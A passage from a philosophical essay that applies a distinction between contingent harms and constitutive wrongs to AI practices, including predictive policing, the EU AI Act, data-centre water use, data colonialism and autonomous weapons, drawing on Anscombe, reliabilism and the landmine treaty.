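The usual reply is that human judges also generalise from other people. A judge who believes that defendants with steady jobs come back to court learned this from earlier defendants. Statistical prediction in criminal justice is also much older than AI. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 1928 study of what predicted success on parole in Illinois, and the long debate over whether experts or formulas predict better. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954 and found that simple formulas usually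 did at least as well as the experts. If judges and programs both generalise from other people, it may seem better to use whichever makes fewer mistakes.

Pointing out that judges also jail people because of predictions is a good reply to someone who objects only to computers. Someone who objects to jailing people because of predictions can answer that judges shouldn't do it either, just as a critic of modified crops could object to selling ordinary pigs. A judge can listen to a defendant explain that he missed a previous hearing because he was in hospital, but a court could also let the program's users take such explanations into account, so this advantage of human judges is contingent.

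A general objection to judging people by statistics would be too broad. Insurers charge young drivers more because other young drivers have accidents, and few people think this wrongs a careful 19-year-old as badly as jailing him would. The difference seems to be that he is entitled to his freedom unless he does something to lose it, while nobody owes him cheap insurance. So the wrong, if there is one, lies in using similar people's behavior to justify taking away something a person is entitled to. Loans and jobs are harder to classify. Nobody is entitled to a particular job, but an applicant may be entitled to have an employer consider her own qualifications.

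### What the EU prohibits and what it allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats some of these practices as unacceptable and others as risky but repairable. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, while systems the Act classes as high-risk are legal if they meet conditions. The recitals, which precede the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons.

Article 5 forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. Profiling means automatically evaluating people by characteristics such as where they were born or how much debt they have. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. In recital 42, lawmakers cite the presumption of innocence and write that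 people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". This reason is constitutive because it applies however accurate the predictions are, since a predicted crime isn't something the person has done.

The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, however. A program that also uses a defendant's criminal record would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned. Her record is at least her own behaviour, but the program would still use other people's behaviour to predict her future from it.

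Article 5 also forbids police to use live facial recognition, or other remote biometric identification, in public places. It makes exceptions where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

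A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

Lawmakers gave both kinds of reason for this ban. In recital 32, they write that live identification can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. Even a perfect system could have these effects. They also mention inaccurate and biased results, which better software could fix, and the lack of time to check a match before acting on it, which a required pause could fix.

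Where the law should draw its line depends on which reason one accepts for banning live facial recognition. The law classes police identification of people from recorded footage as high-risk but does not prohibit it. This makes sense if the main problem with live identification is that police may act too quickly on a false match. But a woman who objects to police knowing that she attended a protest has much the same complaint whether they identify her as she walks past or the next morning. The exceptions to the ban are compatible with either reason. Even if live identification wrongs everyone the camera scans, finding a kidnapped child may outweigh that wrong.

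Two other bans have different grounds. Lawmakers banned software that infers emotions at work and in schools partly because they doubted its scientific basis, which is a contingent reason. They also cited the power that employers and schools have over people. They banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras because the practice adds to the feeling of mass surveillance, which more accurate matching would not reduce.

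The high-risk class includes many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or welfare benefits. Their providers must use suitable data, test for accuracy, keep records and allow human oversight. These requirements address several of the flaws that Wang and colleagues describe, on the assumption that the practice itself is acceptable. Human oversight may achieve less than lawmakers hope. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote identification before anyone acts on it. But the Federation of American Scientists reports that people often miss the software's errors, because they tend to have trouble with the same faces.

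In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the changes make compliance simpler for companies but keep the Act's main provisions. They also ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the new restrictions as covering intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Making a nudifier app's pictures more realistic would only make the wrong worse, so the ban fits with the parts of the Act that address constitutive wrongs.

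The other main change delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026). The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. So the EU postponed the rules meant to repair high-risk systems, while keeping its bans and adding to them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time.

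## The objection that the distinction is ad hoc

The results of the repair test may be convenient for someone who likes AI but dislikes autonomous weapons. They let her say that engineers can fix what is wrong with data centres, but that nobody can fix what is wrong with the weapons. A critic may suspect that she already held both opinions and chose the distinction to fit them.

The objection is that the distinction between contingent harms and constitutive wrongs is ad hoc, meaning that people adopt it only to protect verdicts they already hold, have no independent ground for it, and never get a verdict from it that they dislike.

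### What makes a solution ad hoc

In August 1951 at least five people died after eating bread in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit. Smid, in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, uses the case to test a toy theory that all bread nourishes. We could save the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month. This exception is true, but it doesn't explain why that bread was harmful. It would be better to say that bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, and that this bread contained ergot, which is poisonous. Smid concludes that a solution is ad hoc if it doesn't diagnose the problem or lacks a good explanation, provided that it is reasonable to ask for both.

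An idea is not ad hoc merely because it is convenient for the people who propose it. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* discusses the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier, who in 1845–46 proposed an unseen planet, later found to be Neptune, to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. They were trying to rescue Newton's theory and had no other evidence for the planet, but there is no sign that other astronomers thought the proposal unsound.

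An idea can be ad hoc even if we keep finding cases that fit it. Suppose a creationist says that God planted fossils to test our faith. Every new fossil fits this hypothesis, but Schindler still considers it ad hoc.

The distinction between contingent harms and constitutive wrongs explains why water use is fixable and autonomous weapons are not. An operator can stop taking a farmer's water and still run a data centre, but an army can't stop machines from choosing targets and still use autonomous weapons. Without that explanation, treating the two cases differently would be much like making an exception for one village's bread. The same explanation applies to hidden microphones and uninvited naps, so people didn't have to invent it for AI. It does depend on how the practice is defined, though, and a critic can fairly ask who decides that.

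### Computation or extraction

For data centres, the practice was running many computers in one place to provide computing to people elsewhere. Some prominent critics of the industry would find this description far too narrow.

Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, writes that how we define AI affects how people value and govern it. If we define it by its algorithms, we are likely to care about technical progress and forget the harm it does to the planet. She uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital. She calls it an extractive industry because it depends on exploiting energy and minerals, cheap labour and huge amounts of data. In an extract from *Empire of AI* on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, Hao makes a similar charge, comparing AI companies to the European empires, which "seized and extracted resources that were not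 their own".

*Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) argues that companies are colonising human life by continuously collecting data about it. Couldry and Mejias mean this literally. They think companies now take people's social lives for profit, as colonial powers took land and minerals.

If these writers are right, taking resources from others is part of what the industry does, and no engineer could remove it. A sceptic might then say that we can get whichever answer we want from the repair test, because AI's problems count as fixable if we call it "computation" but not if we call it "extraction".

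The choice of description matters less than this suggests:

| Practice | Could it continue without using the farmers' water? | Could it continue without taking what belongs to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Running computers for people elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Training AI on as much human writing as possible | Yes | Perhaps, if the writers agreed |
| Taking other people's resources for profit | Yes, by taking something else | No |

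The farmers' loss is contingent however the company's activity is described, since even an extractive company could leave their river alone and take lithium or data from somebody else. Calling the activity "extraction" raises a separate objection, that companies take what isn't theirs, which air cooling would not answer. Both objections could be sound, since a company can run computers and extract resources at the same time, much as the landlord who hid a microphone was both monitoring his property and spying on his tenant.

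The critics also differ over whether AI has to be extractive. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Hao calls the "one-size-fits-all model of AI development" inherently colonial, but she praises a speech recognition tool built by Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori-language radio station in New Zealand. The station wanted to transcribe its archive for people learning the language, consulted its community throughout, and decided never to give the data to big technology companies. So Hao treats extraction as constitutive of one way of building AI but contingent for AI in general.

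In 2023 the Green European Journal asked Crawford whether anyone could create large language models without so much extraction. She mentioned research on models that need less data and energy, but said the field widely believed in making models bigger. Instead of asking whether the industry could be different, she said, "we should look at how it works right now". In effect she declined to apply the repair test, which is reasonable for someone documenting present harms. But a widespread belief in bigger models doesn't make extraction part of what a language model is. At most it makes extraction inseparable from these models in practice, for as long as the best ones need so many resources.

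Couldry and Mejias oppose letting people own their data or charge for it, because this would legitimise collecting it, and they say that whether people consented is "beside the point". They believe continuous monitoring intrudes on a "space of the self" without which nobody can be free. They therefore object to a constitutive feature of the practice they describe. An article in Truthout, by contrast, objects to a business model that "treats our lives in data form as its free input". If the trouble is that the input is free, payment would help. Someone who would still object after being paid fairly has a complaint more like Couldry and Mejias's.

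They also object to the assumption that collecting data is the only path to knowledge, which neither payment nor consent would change. (Mumford, in a commentary on data colonialism, finds the concept useful but thinks it makes too little of this point, because it mainly explains the collection of data as resource extraction.)

### Anscombe on describing an act

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed a similar difficulty in Kant's ethics. Kant held that you should act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow. Suppose a man lies to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding. If his principle is to lie whenever it suits him, it fails Kant's test, but if his principle is to lie to murderers to save lives, it seems to pass.

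Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule "useless" without stipulations about which descriptions of an act are relevant. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything else. She made the same complaint about Mill, since we can describe almost any action so that it falls under several principles of utility.

The repair test needs a stipulation too. But another part of Anscombe's paper suggests that we can't choose descriptions however we like. She considers what makes it true that she owes her grocer money. He had potatoes carted to her house and left there, which normally means he supplied her with potatoes. If she had ordered them and he sent a bill, she owes him for them. Special circumstances could always change this, for example if the potatoes were props for a play, but she can't escape the debt just by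 preferring another description.

Similarly, a company that pumps water from a river may or may not be taking it from the farmers downstream. That depends on whether the farmers had a right to the water, whether they agreed to the pumping, and what they got in return. Someone who calls the company's business "extraction" should be able to point to facts like these.

The law won't always settle the matter, because people may object to the law itself. Couldry and Mejias discuss Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who did not oppose colonialism. He held that the European conquests created a new legal order, and did not pretend that they were legal in the ordinary sense. Couldry and Mejias think companies' right to the data they collect is no better than colonial states' right to land they had simply occupied. So a company can't refute the charge of extraction merely by showing that it broke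 no law.

### The generality problem

Philosophers who study knowledge have worked for decades on a closely related puzzle. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so the process behind it should be reliable.

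But several descriptions are true of the process Smith used. She was forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She was also recognising a maple by its distinctive look, which is more reliable. And she was identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, though in this case the obstruction was a window. Until reliabilists say which kind of process counts, their theory doesn't imply anything about Smith's belief.

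Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, so reliabilists can't pick a kind of process for each case to match what they already think. It must give defensible results. And it must not build the verdict into the kinds of process it recognises, for example by recognising only "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They compare a theorist who breaks the first condition to someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and decides what makes a horse suitable after seeing which one won.

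These rules also suit the repair test. Someone who calls a practice "stealing water" has described it as wrong before asking whether it is. Calling it "extraction" can do this less obviously, since the word can mean either removing something or taking it without any right. A defender of the industry can likewise assume the practice is acceptable by calling it "responsible innovation".

Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for solving the generality problem were "worse than bleak", and according to PhilArchive's overview, it is still undecided whether any of the proposed solutions works. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution, and Conee replies to him in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). A defender of the repair test could similarly argue that anyone who judges kinds of acts has to say which kind an act belongs to, as Anscombe's complaints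 about Kant and Mill illustrate. This is true, but it doesn't solve the problem for the repair test.

### Choosing a description

One precaution is to fix the description before asking whether the objection would survive. This stops people from changing the description once they see the result, as the man at the racecourse does. But a person who can foresee the result can still choose a description that produces it. It helps if people who expect to disagree about the verdict agree on the description first, though Crawford and a cooling engineer might never agree on one.

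Another suggestion is to identify a practice by what its participants could not give up. This works well for data centres, whose operators could not give up computing but would stop evaporating water if something else cooled their computers as cheaply. Similarly, *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) proposes focusing on kinds of belief-forming process that play an important role in the believer's life.

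This suggestion works less well for weapons. Suppose a general uses autonomous weapons only because the enemy jams his radio links. If he had a link that nobody could jam, he would gladly let officers choose the targets. He could give up letting a machine choose, so on this suggestion it isn't part of his practice. But a person about to be attacked by one of his machines has just as much reason to object as if the general preferred machines to officers. Participants know what they are trying to do, but they shouldn't have the only say in describing what they do to other people.

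We can also ask what remedy the person complaining would accept. The farmer would accept a data centre that did not affect the river. That change would not satisfy a Māori speaker who objects to a foreign company taking recordings of her grandmother, but she might accept a system that her own community controlled. Asking this is often the quickest way to find out which practice and which feature someone has in mind. It isn't decisive, because people sometimes accept too little or demand too much, so we still have to ask what they have reason to accept.

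None of these methods picks out a single correct description for every technology, but the repair test needs one less than reliabilism does. A reliabilist has to say whether Smith's belief is justified, and can't answer that it is justified if the process is described as seeing but unjustified if it is described as looking through an obstruction. Someone using the repair test can say that an objection applies to a contingent feature of one practice and a constitutive feature of another, because the same people may be engaged in both.

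Whether a planter who grows cotton with slave labour commits a contingent or a constitutive wrong depends on how we describe his practice. If the practice is growing cotton, slavery is contingent, because people can grow cotton without it. If the practice is keeping slaves, the wrong is constitutive. Under either description he has to free the slaves, and he can't answer the objection to slavery by building them better cabins.

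Defenders of a practice can still make almost any harm look inseparable from it by describing the practice narrowly enough. For example, a company might say that its practice is building the most capable language model in the world, and that nobody can do this without enormous amounts of data and electricity. Even if that is true, Hao would ask why a country that wants to help farmers or preserve a language needs such a model.

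Only the version of the objection about descriptions succeeds, and only in part. No general rule determines which practice a technology belongs to, so claims such as "the harms of AI are contingent" and "AI is inherently extractive" mean little until the speaker names a practice. A speaker who keeps changing the practice to suit the verdict is being ad hoc.

### Repair or replacement

Any practice can be repaired if we may change as much of it as we like. The company that turned old people into slurry could make the slurry from turnips instead. This would still relieve the food shortage, but it would be a different practice rather than a better version of the old one, because the company would be pursuing the same aim through a different type of act.

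Suppose an army has a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, and adds a step in which an officer must choose each target. The army has then replaced the practice of letting a machine select whom to attack with a different practice, though an engineer might call the change a repair because the sensors and the missile are the same.

The engineer could reply that the practice was really attacking the enemy with guided missiles, in which case the army has repaired it. As with the planter, this changes the label more than the substance. Whichever of them is right, the army has met the objection to the machine choosing, because the machine no longer chooses.

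One sign that a practice has been replaced is that people who wanted the original lose what they wanted it for. An army that puts an officer back in charge loses some of the speed and protection from jamming that autonomy gave it. In data collection, the legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed a principle of "semantic discontinuity", which would limit how far companies can combine separate sets of data to draw conclusions that people never agreed to. Couldry and Mejias point out that companies collect data precisely so that they can combine it without limit. A company that obeyed Cohen's principle might keep its servers and customers, but its business would be rather different.

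The boundary isn't always clear. Suppose the weapon proposes 30 targets and the officer has 90 seconds to approve them, or three seconds each. If she approves them all without looking, the machine is still choosing, even if the manual says the decision is hers. If she has an hour, examines the evidence and rejects ten of them, she is choosing. Many cases fall in between, and no exact number of seconds separates one practice from the other.

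The difference can be real even if its boundary is blurred, just as day and night differ despite dusk. But governments could exploit the blur by adding a button for an officer to press and announcing that humans are now in control. To find out whether the practice has changed, we would need to know what the officer sees, how long she has to decide, and what happens to her if she refuses.

### Selective use

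People tend to call a harm fixable when they like the technology and inherent when they don't. An executive who sells chatbots may treat every complaint as a bug to fix in the next version, while someone who loathes chatbots may treat a single bug as proof of a flaw inherent in AI.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, fears that governments and companies will use the language of safety in this way. Calling AI "safe", he worries, could give a "veneer of safety" to systems that do structural harm, such as software that sets gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profits. Such software could pass every security test and never crash, and workers could still complain that the platform pays them too little. He also thinks discussions of AI safety favour harms that people can see. If a system rejects a woman's job application for reasons connected with her sex and gives no explanation, she may never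 learn that she has grounds for complaint, so nobody will try to fix the system.

This is a fair criticism of people who apply the distinction selectively, but it doesn't show that the distinction is faulty. A health inspector who visits only the restaurants of people he dislikes is being unfair, but the rats he finds are still there. The remedy is to inspect the other restaurants too.

To apply the repair test evenly, someone who likes a technology should look for objections that would remain if it worked perfectly, and someone who dislikes it should ask which of her objections would disappear. It also helps to imagine someone else doing the same thing. Suppose an advertising company secretly tracks people's phones to record where they go, and a cancer charity does the same to study pollution. If the advertiser wrongs people by not telling them, so does the charity. The charity's research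 may outweigh the wrong, but its supporters can't dismiss the secrecy as a technical detail if they condemn the advertiser for it.

### Unwelcome verdicts

The critic's remaining complaint was that people who use the distinction never reach a verdict they dislike. Comstock is a counterexample, because he gave up his opposition to agricultural biotechnology partly because he found the intrinsic objections weak. People who apply the repair test consistently to AI should also expect to dislike some of their verdicts.

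The strongest objections to autonomous weapons don't support banning all of them. A warship's missile defence system, for example, attacks objects, not people. It might mistake an airliner for a missile, which would be a terrible harm, but better identification would prevent it. Read literally, Pope Leo's rule against entrusting "irreversible decisions" to artificial systems might cover even this case, since destroying a missile is irreversible, but he probably doesn't mean to forbid a defence that saves sailors' lives.

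Campaigners will also have to drop some arguments as machines improve. A campaigner who has spent years warning that a machine can't tell a soldier from a child should stop if machines learn to tell them apart reliably. She would still have arguments about dignity and responsibility, but these are more controversial, and some of her supporters may have joined her only because they feared mistakes.

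A campaigner who objects that a weapon is too inaccurate might be tempted to raise the standard each time the weapon meets it. That would be ad hoc, much like Smid's example of a parapsychologist who explains away failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers disturb psychic phenomena. The campaigner would be in a better position if she had said from the beginning how accurate the weapon would have to be, because people could then check whether she kept her word.

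The verdict on concentrated power may be unwelcome to people who worry about AI and hope a careful company will build the most powerful systems first. In her interview with the AI Now Institute, Hao describes companies that say they are a "good empire" and must have supreme control over AI so that a "bad actor" doesn't get it. If subjecting people to unchecked power wrongs them, as critics of domination believe, a company with that power wrongs them even if its intentions are good.

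Critics of these companies have to accept the same verdict about organisations they prefer. Hao would like communities to control their own AI systems, and on her account Te Hiku Media constantly consults the people it serves. But if a community organisation held recordings of everyone's voices and its members could not challenge how it used them, they would have the same complaint against it as against a company in California.

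## Harms that could be fixed but are not, and how much the distinction weighs

A company whose cooling towers are drying up a farmer's well can truthfully tell him that it could cool its computers with air instead. If it never switches, he loses as much water as he would if air cooling didn't exist. The harm is still contingent, and the company can cite the possible fix for years without spending anything on it.

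### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether what you ought to do now depends on what you could do later or on what you would in fact do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the standard example in a 1986 paper. As *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes it, a professor is invited to review a book. Nobody would do it better, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome.

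The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version of an example it credits to Holly Smith, in which a professor is asked to comment on a paper by a graduate student who needs comments before applying for jobs. If he accepts, he will not write the comments, and she will get no job offer. If he declines, she will find someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact turn out worse.

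Actualism has the opposite fault, since it seems to excuse the professor from the work because he is lazy. It also appears to make contradictory demands. Jackson and Pargetter say that he ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write the review, and he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would put it off, so it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

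The philosopher Travis Timmerman describes a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". The practical "ought" takes a person's failings into account, and may require her to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

A company that wants to build in a dry valley is in the professor's position if its directors would keep postponing the air cooling. A possibilist would tell them to build and install the air cooling, while an actualist would tell them not to build. Neither would approve of building and leaving the towers running, so "we could fix it" is no defence on either theory. If anything, the available fix strengthens the farmer's complaint, because the company chooses not to use it.

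Possibilism doesn't require a city council to rely on the company's promises either. Under the theory, each of us has to consider what we ourselves could do, and the councillors can't install the cooling. When they decide whether to let the company build, they have to consider, among other things, what it is likely to do.

### What a possible repair is worth

Imagine a practice that does 100 units of harm a year. A repair would cut this to 5, but there is only a 20% chance that the operator will make it. Judged by what the operator could do, the practice costs 5 units a year. Judged by what we can expect, it costs:

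(0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 100) = 81

If the practice also does 50 units of good a year, it is well worth having with 5 units of harm but not with 81. The chance of repair would have to be above about 53% for the expected harm to fall below 50.

This calculation assumes that the operator makes the repair immediately or never. Perhaps instead there is a fresh 20% chance every year until the operator makes it. Over ten years, the expected harm in each case is:

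| When the operator makes the repair | Expected harm over ten years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 50 |
| 20% chance each year until it happens | 389 |
| 20% chance now, otherwise never | 810 |
| Never | 1,000 |

If the operator has a new chance to make the repair each year, it is 89% likely to do so within the decade. The expected harm is still nearly eight times what it would be if the operator made the repair immediately.

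A council can also make the repair more likely. It can refuse to connect the site until the air cooling works, so that the council is choosing between 5 units of harm and none. Or it can charge more for the harm than the repair costs. The surcharge Tucson proposed for Project Blue's water was probably too small for that.

In real cases nobody knows that the chance is 20%. The operator has a reason to exaggerate it, and opponents have a reason to play it down. The operator's record at its last three sites is probably better evidence than either side's claims about the next one.

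### Technological fixes

Some repairs are more likely than others because fewer people have to cooperate. The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, made this a general argument for engineering. Solving a social problem by persuasion means getting many people to change their habits, while a new device may work even if they don't. A safer car, for example, protects people who ignore campaigns for careful driving. Weinberg called such devices technological fixes, a term that Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates to 1965.

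One of Weinberg's own proposals shows how a fix can leave the original wrong unaddressed. In August 1965, riots lasted six days in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Technology and Society's *Book Review* recounts that Weinberg, noticing that riots usually happened in hot weather, wrote to one of President Johnson's advisers to suggest giving air conditioners to people in slums. But police brutality had set off the riots, and air conditioning would not have resolved people's complaint against the police.

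Weinberg did not think fixes were complete solutions. Newberry points out in *Technological Fix* that Weinberg conceded they are temporary, "do not get to the heart of the problem", and create new problems.

Evgeny Morozov criticises this way of thinking, which he calls solutionism, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He argues that people with a tool tend to redescribe untidy parts of life as problems it can solve. One of his examples is BinCam, an experimental rubbish bin that photographed what people threw away and put the pictures on Facebook to encourage them to recycle. Morozov worries that people who recycle for a score may stop thinking about why recycling matters.

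People's reasons for fixing a harm matter more in some cases than in others. The farmer doesn't mind whether the company switches to air cooling out of kindness or to avoid a fine. Morozov's criticism applies better to the air conditioners, because an easy fix can make people less likely to attempt a harder one. The air conditioners could have let officials feel that they had dealt with Watts while the police carried on as before.

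### Grave harms and slight wrongs

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The harm was contingent because the company could have made the same pesticide while storing far less of the gas.

A constitutive wrong can be much less serious than a contingent harm. Telling your host that you enjoyed an overcooked fish is a constitutive wrong, if it is wrong at all, because the lie is meant to deceive him and telling it more skilfully would not change that. Hardly anyone would consider it as serious as the Bhopal gas leak, a contingent harm that better safety measures could have prevented.

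The repair test shows only whether engineers could answer an objection. To judge how serious the objection is, we still have to ask how many people the practice affects, what they lose and what they are owed. People easily infer "this is very bad" from "nobody can fix this", perhaps because the usual examples of constitutive wrongs are killing and slavery.

### A weapon that spares forty civilians

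Someone who thinks that autonomous weapons wrong the people they target still has to decide what to do if the weapons save lives. Suppose human soldiers would accidentally kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. We might expect figures like these if Arkin is right that machines could behave better than soldiers.

An absolutist would refuse to use the weapons whatever the numbers. Other deontologists accept what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which forbid certain kinds of act unless the results of refusing would be bad enough. This view, known as threshold deontology, fits what most people think about shooting a bystander in the leg to save a million lives, which is that it is permissible.

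Whether forty lives are enough depends on how grave the wrong is. Threshold deontologists usually set a very high threshold for deliberately killing an innocent person. But the combatants whom the machines attack would be lawful targets for soldiers too, and many of them would die either way. On this view, the army wrongs them by the way it chooses them for death. It is hard to believe that this wrong outweighs forty lives, because somebody would have to tell forty families that their relatives died so that the army could kill enemy soldiers more respectfully.

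Deontologists often say that killing people is worse than failing to save them. That doesn't help much here, because the army kills the civilians whichever weapons it uses.

They could reply that the 60 people the machines would kill might not all be among the 100 the soldiers would kill. If the soldiers would have spared 20 of them, then using the machines saves 60 people but kills 20 others. The death toll is still 60, but it doesn't reflect the complaint those 20 have.

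Thresholds are also awkward to apply. If the threshold is 50 lives, one campaign that spares 40 civilians falls short, but two such campaigns together spare 80. An army could justify the weapons by counting the campaigns together. A threshold deontologist could answer that two campaigns also wrong more combatants, so the threshold should rise with the number of people wronged. This reply is reasonable, but it begins to resemble the consequentialist's method of adding everything up.

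Better engineering would matter even to someone who thinks the wrong is constitutive, because it would make the wrong easier to justify without removing it. If a weapon killed 10 civilians instead of 100, sparing 90 might meet the threshold for justifying its use when sparing 40 did not.

### Consequentialists and Hare's two levels

A consequentialist may deny that there is any wrong here for the forty lives to outweigh. If only results make acts right or wrong, no act is wrong just because of the kind of act it is, so there are no constitutive wrongs. She can still use the repair test to find out which harms engineers could remove. But if the weapons would spare forty people and have no other effects, she would say the army ought to use them.

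Some consequentialists do not go this far. Rawling describes a consequentialist who thinks that intentionally killing innocent people is bad and that we should therefore minimise such killings, if necessary by committing one ourselves. She can agree that a practice may contain something bad that no engineer could remove, but she denies that this is enough to rule the practice out.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, gave consequentialists a reason to treat some acts as wrong in themselves. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles we learned when young and feel guilty if we break them. At the critical level, we ask which principles would have the best results if people absorbed them.

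Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically all the time. The rest of us have limited time and information, and we easily persuade ourselves that the exception we want is justified, so we will often do better if we refuse even to consider certain acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports that consequentialists who judge acts by general rules similarly defend their view by saying it would not permit killing innocent people to bring about a better outcome.

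A general with a new weapon, for example, should not do the calculation himself, because he wants to win and the estimate of 60 deaths may come from the manufacturer. Forbidding machines to choose whom to kill might save more lives than asking every general to judge whether his own case is an exception.

But this defence of the rule depends on evidence. If twenty years of independent records showed that the weapons reliably spared civilians, Hare would have to consider teaching people a different rule, while Pope Leo could keep his rule. On Hare's view, it may be wise to treat the wrong as constitutive even though it is ultimately contingent. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that people can keep the two levels apart. A soldier who regards his horror at an act as merely a useful habit may find that horror easier to overcome.

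### The treaty against landmines

The distinction between contingent harms and constitutive wrongs does not settle whether governments should regulate a practice or ban it. Nobody wants the police to investigate white lies, and most of us would rather have judges authorise covert surveillance in some cases than forbid it in all of them, though both practices may involve constitutive wrongs. Governments also ban things partly because of contingent harms, as the EU did with live facial recognition. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines, even those designed to destroy or deactivate themselves.

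EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines* quotes a 1997 statement by Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the treaty. She made two complaints about mines: they cannot distinguish a soldier from a grandmother collecting firewood, and they remain dangerous after the war ends. The years of danger are contingent, because a mine that blows itself up after two days is still a mine. But the grandmother is no safer during those two days, so self-destruction does not resolve the first complaint.

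Governments had tried regulation the year before, when they agreed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol required mines scattered from a distance, for example by aircraft, to destroy themselves, with a backup to deactivate any that failed to do so. According to the White House (1997), the two mechanisms together had to be 99.9% reliable, but Human Rights Watch (2004) points out that the protocol allowed self-destruction alone to fail 10% of the time.

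Of 100,000 such mines, 10,000 might be left unexploded, and 100 of those might still work. A clearance team can't tell which 100, so it has to treat all 10,000 as dangerous. Long-lived mines also remained legal. Writing in *Comment* as the Red Cross's director of law and principles, Sandoz complained that the new rules would do nothing for a civilian who stepped on a mine.

The United States joined the treaty negotiations late, at the final conference in Oslo in September 1997. Its requests included an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years and a waiver for its "mixed" systems, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. A mixed system surrounds anti-tank mines with smaller devices that stop enemy soldiers from removing them.

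In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) explained why the United States would not sign the landmine treaty. He said that the mines maiming children in Angola and Cambodia were long-lived. The United States had tested thousands of self-destructing mines, he said, and all but one had destroyed themselves on time, and that one was an hour late. As far as he knew, these mines had never killed or maimed a civilian. He also argued that American and South Korean troops needed mines to slow an invasion by a million North Koreans, and that the mines in the border zone were in marked fields where no civilians lived.

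There was a tactical argument too. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that American "smart" mines usually lasted no more than 48 hours, so a commander could use them to stop an attack and then counterattack over the same ground.

The negotiators refused. According to the Los Angeles Times, supporters of the treaty did not want to create loopholes. Analysts said they were also reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while forbidding poor countries the cheap mines they could make themselves. Maslen and Herby, who took part in the negotiations for the Red Cross, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that one country asked for permission to use mines "under exceptional circumstances". The others thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

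Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference rejected this too, partly because nobody believed that such mines existed or were in development. Jody Williams's complaint about the grandmother would not apply to such a mine. But the mine would be an autonomous weapon because it would select whom to attack, so the objections about dignity and responsibility would apply instead.

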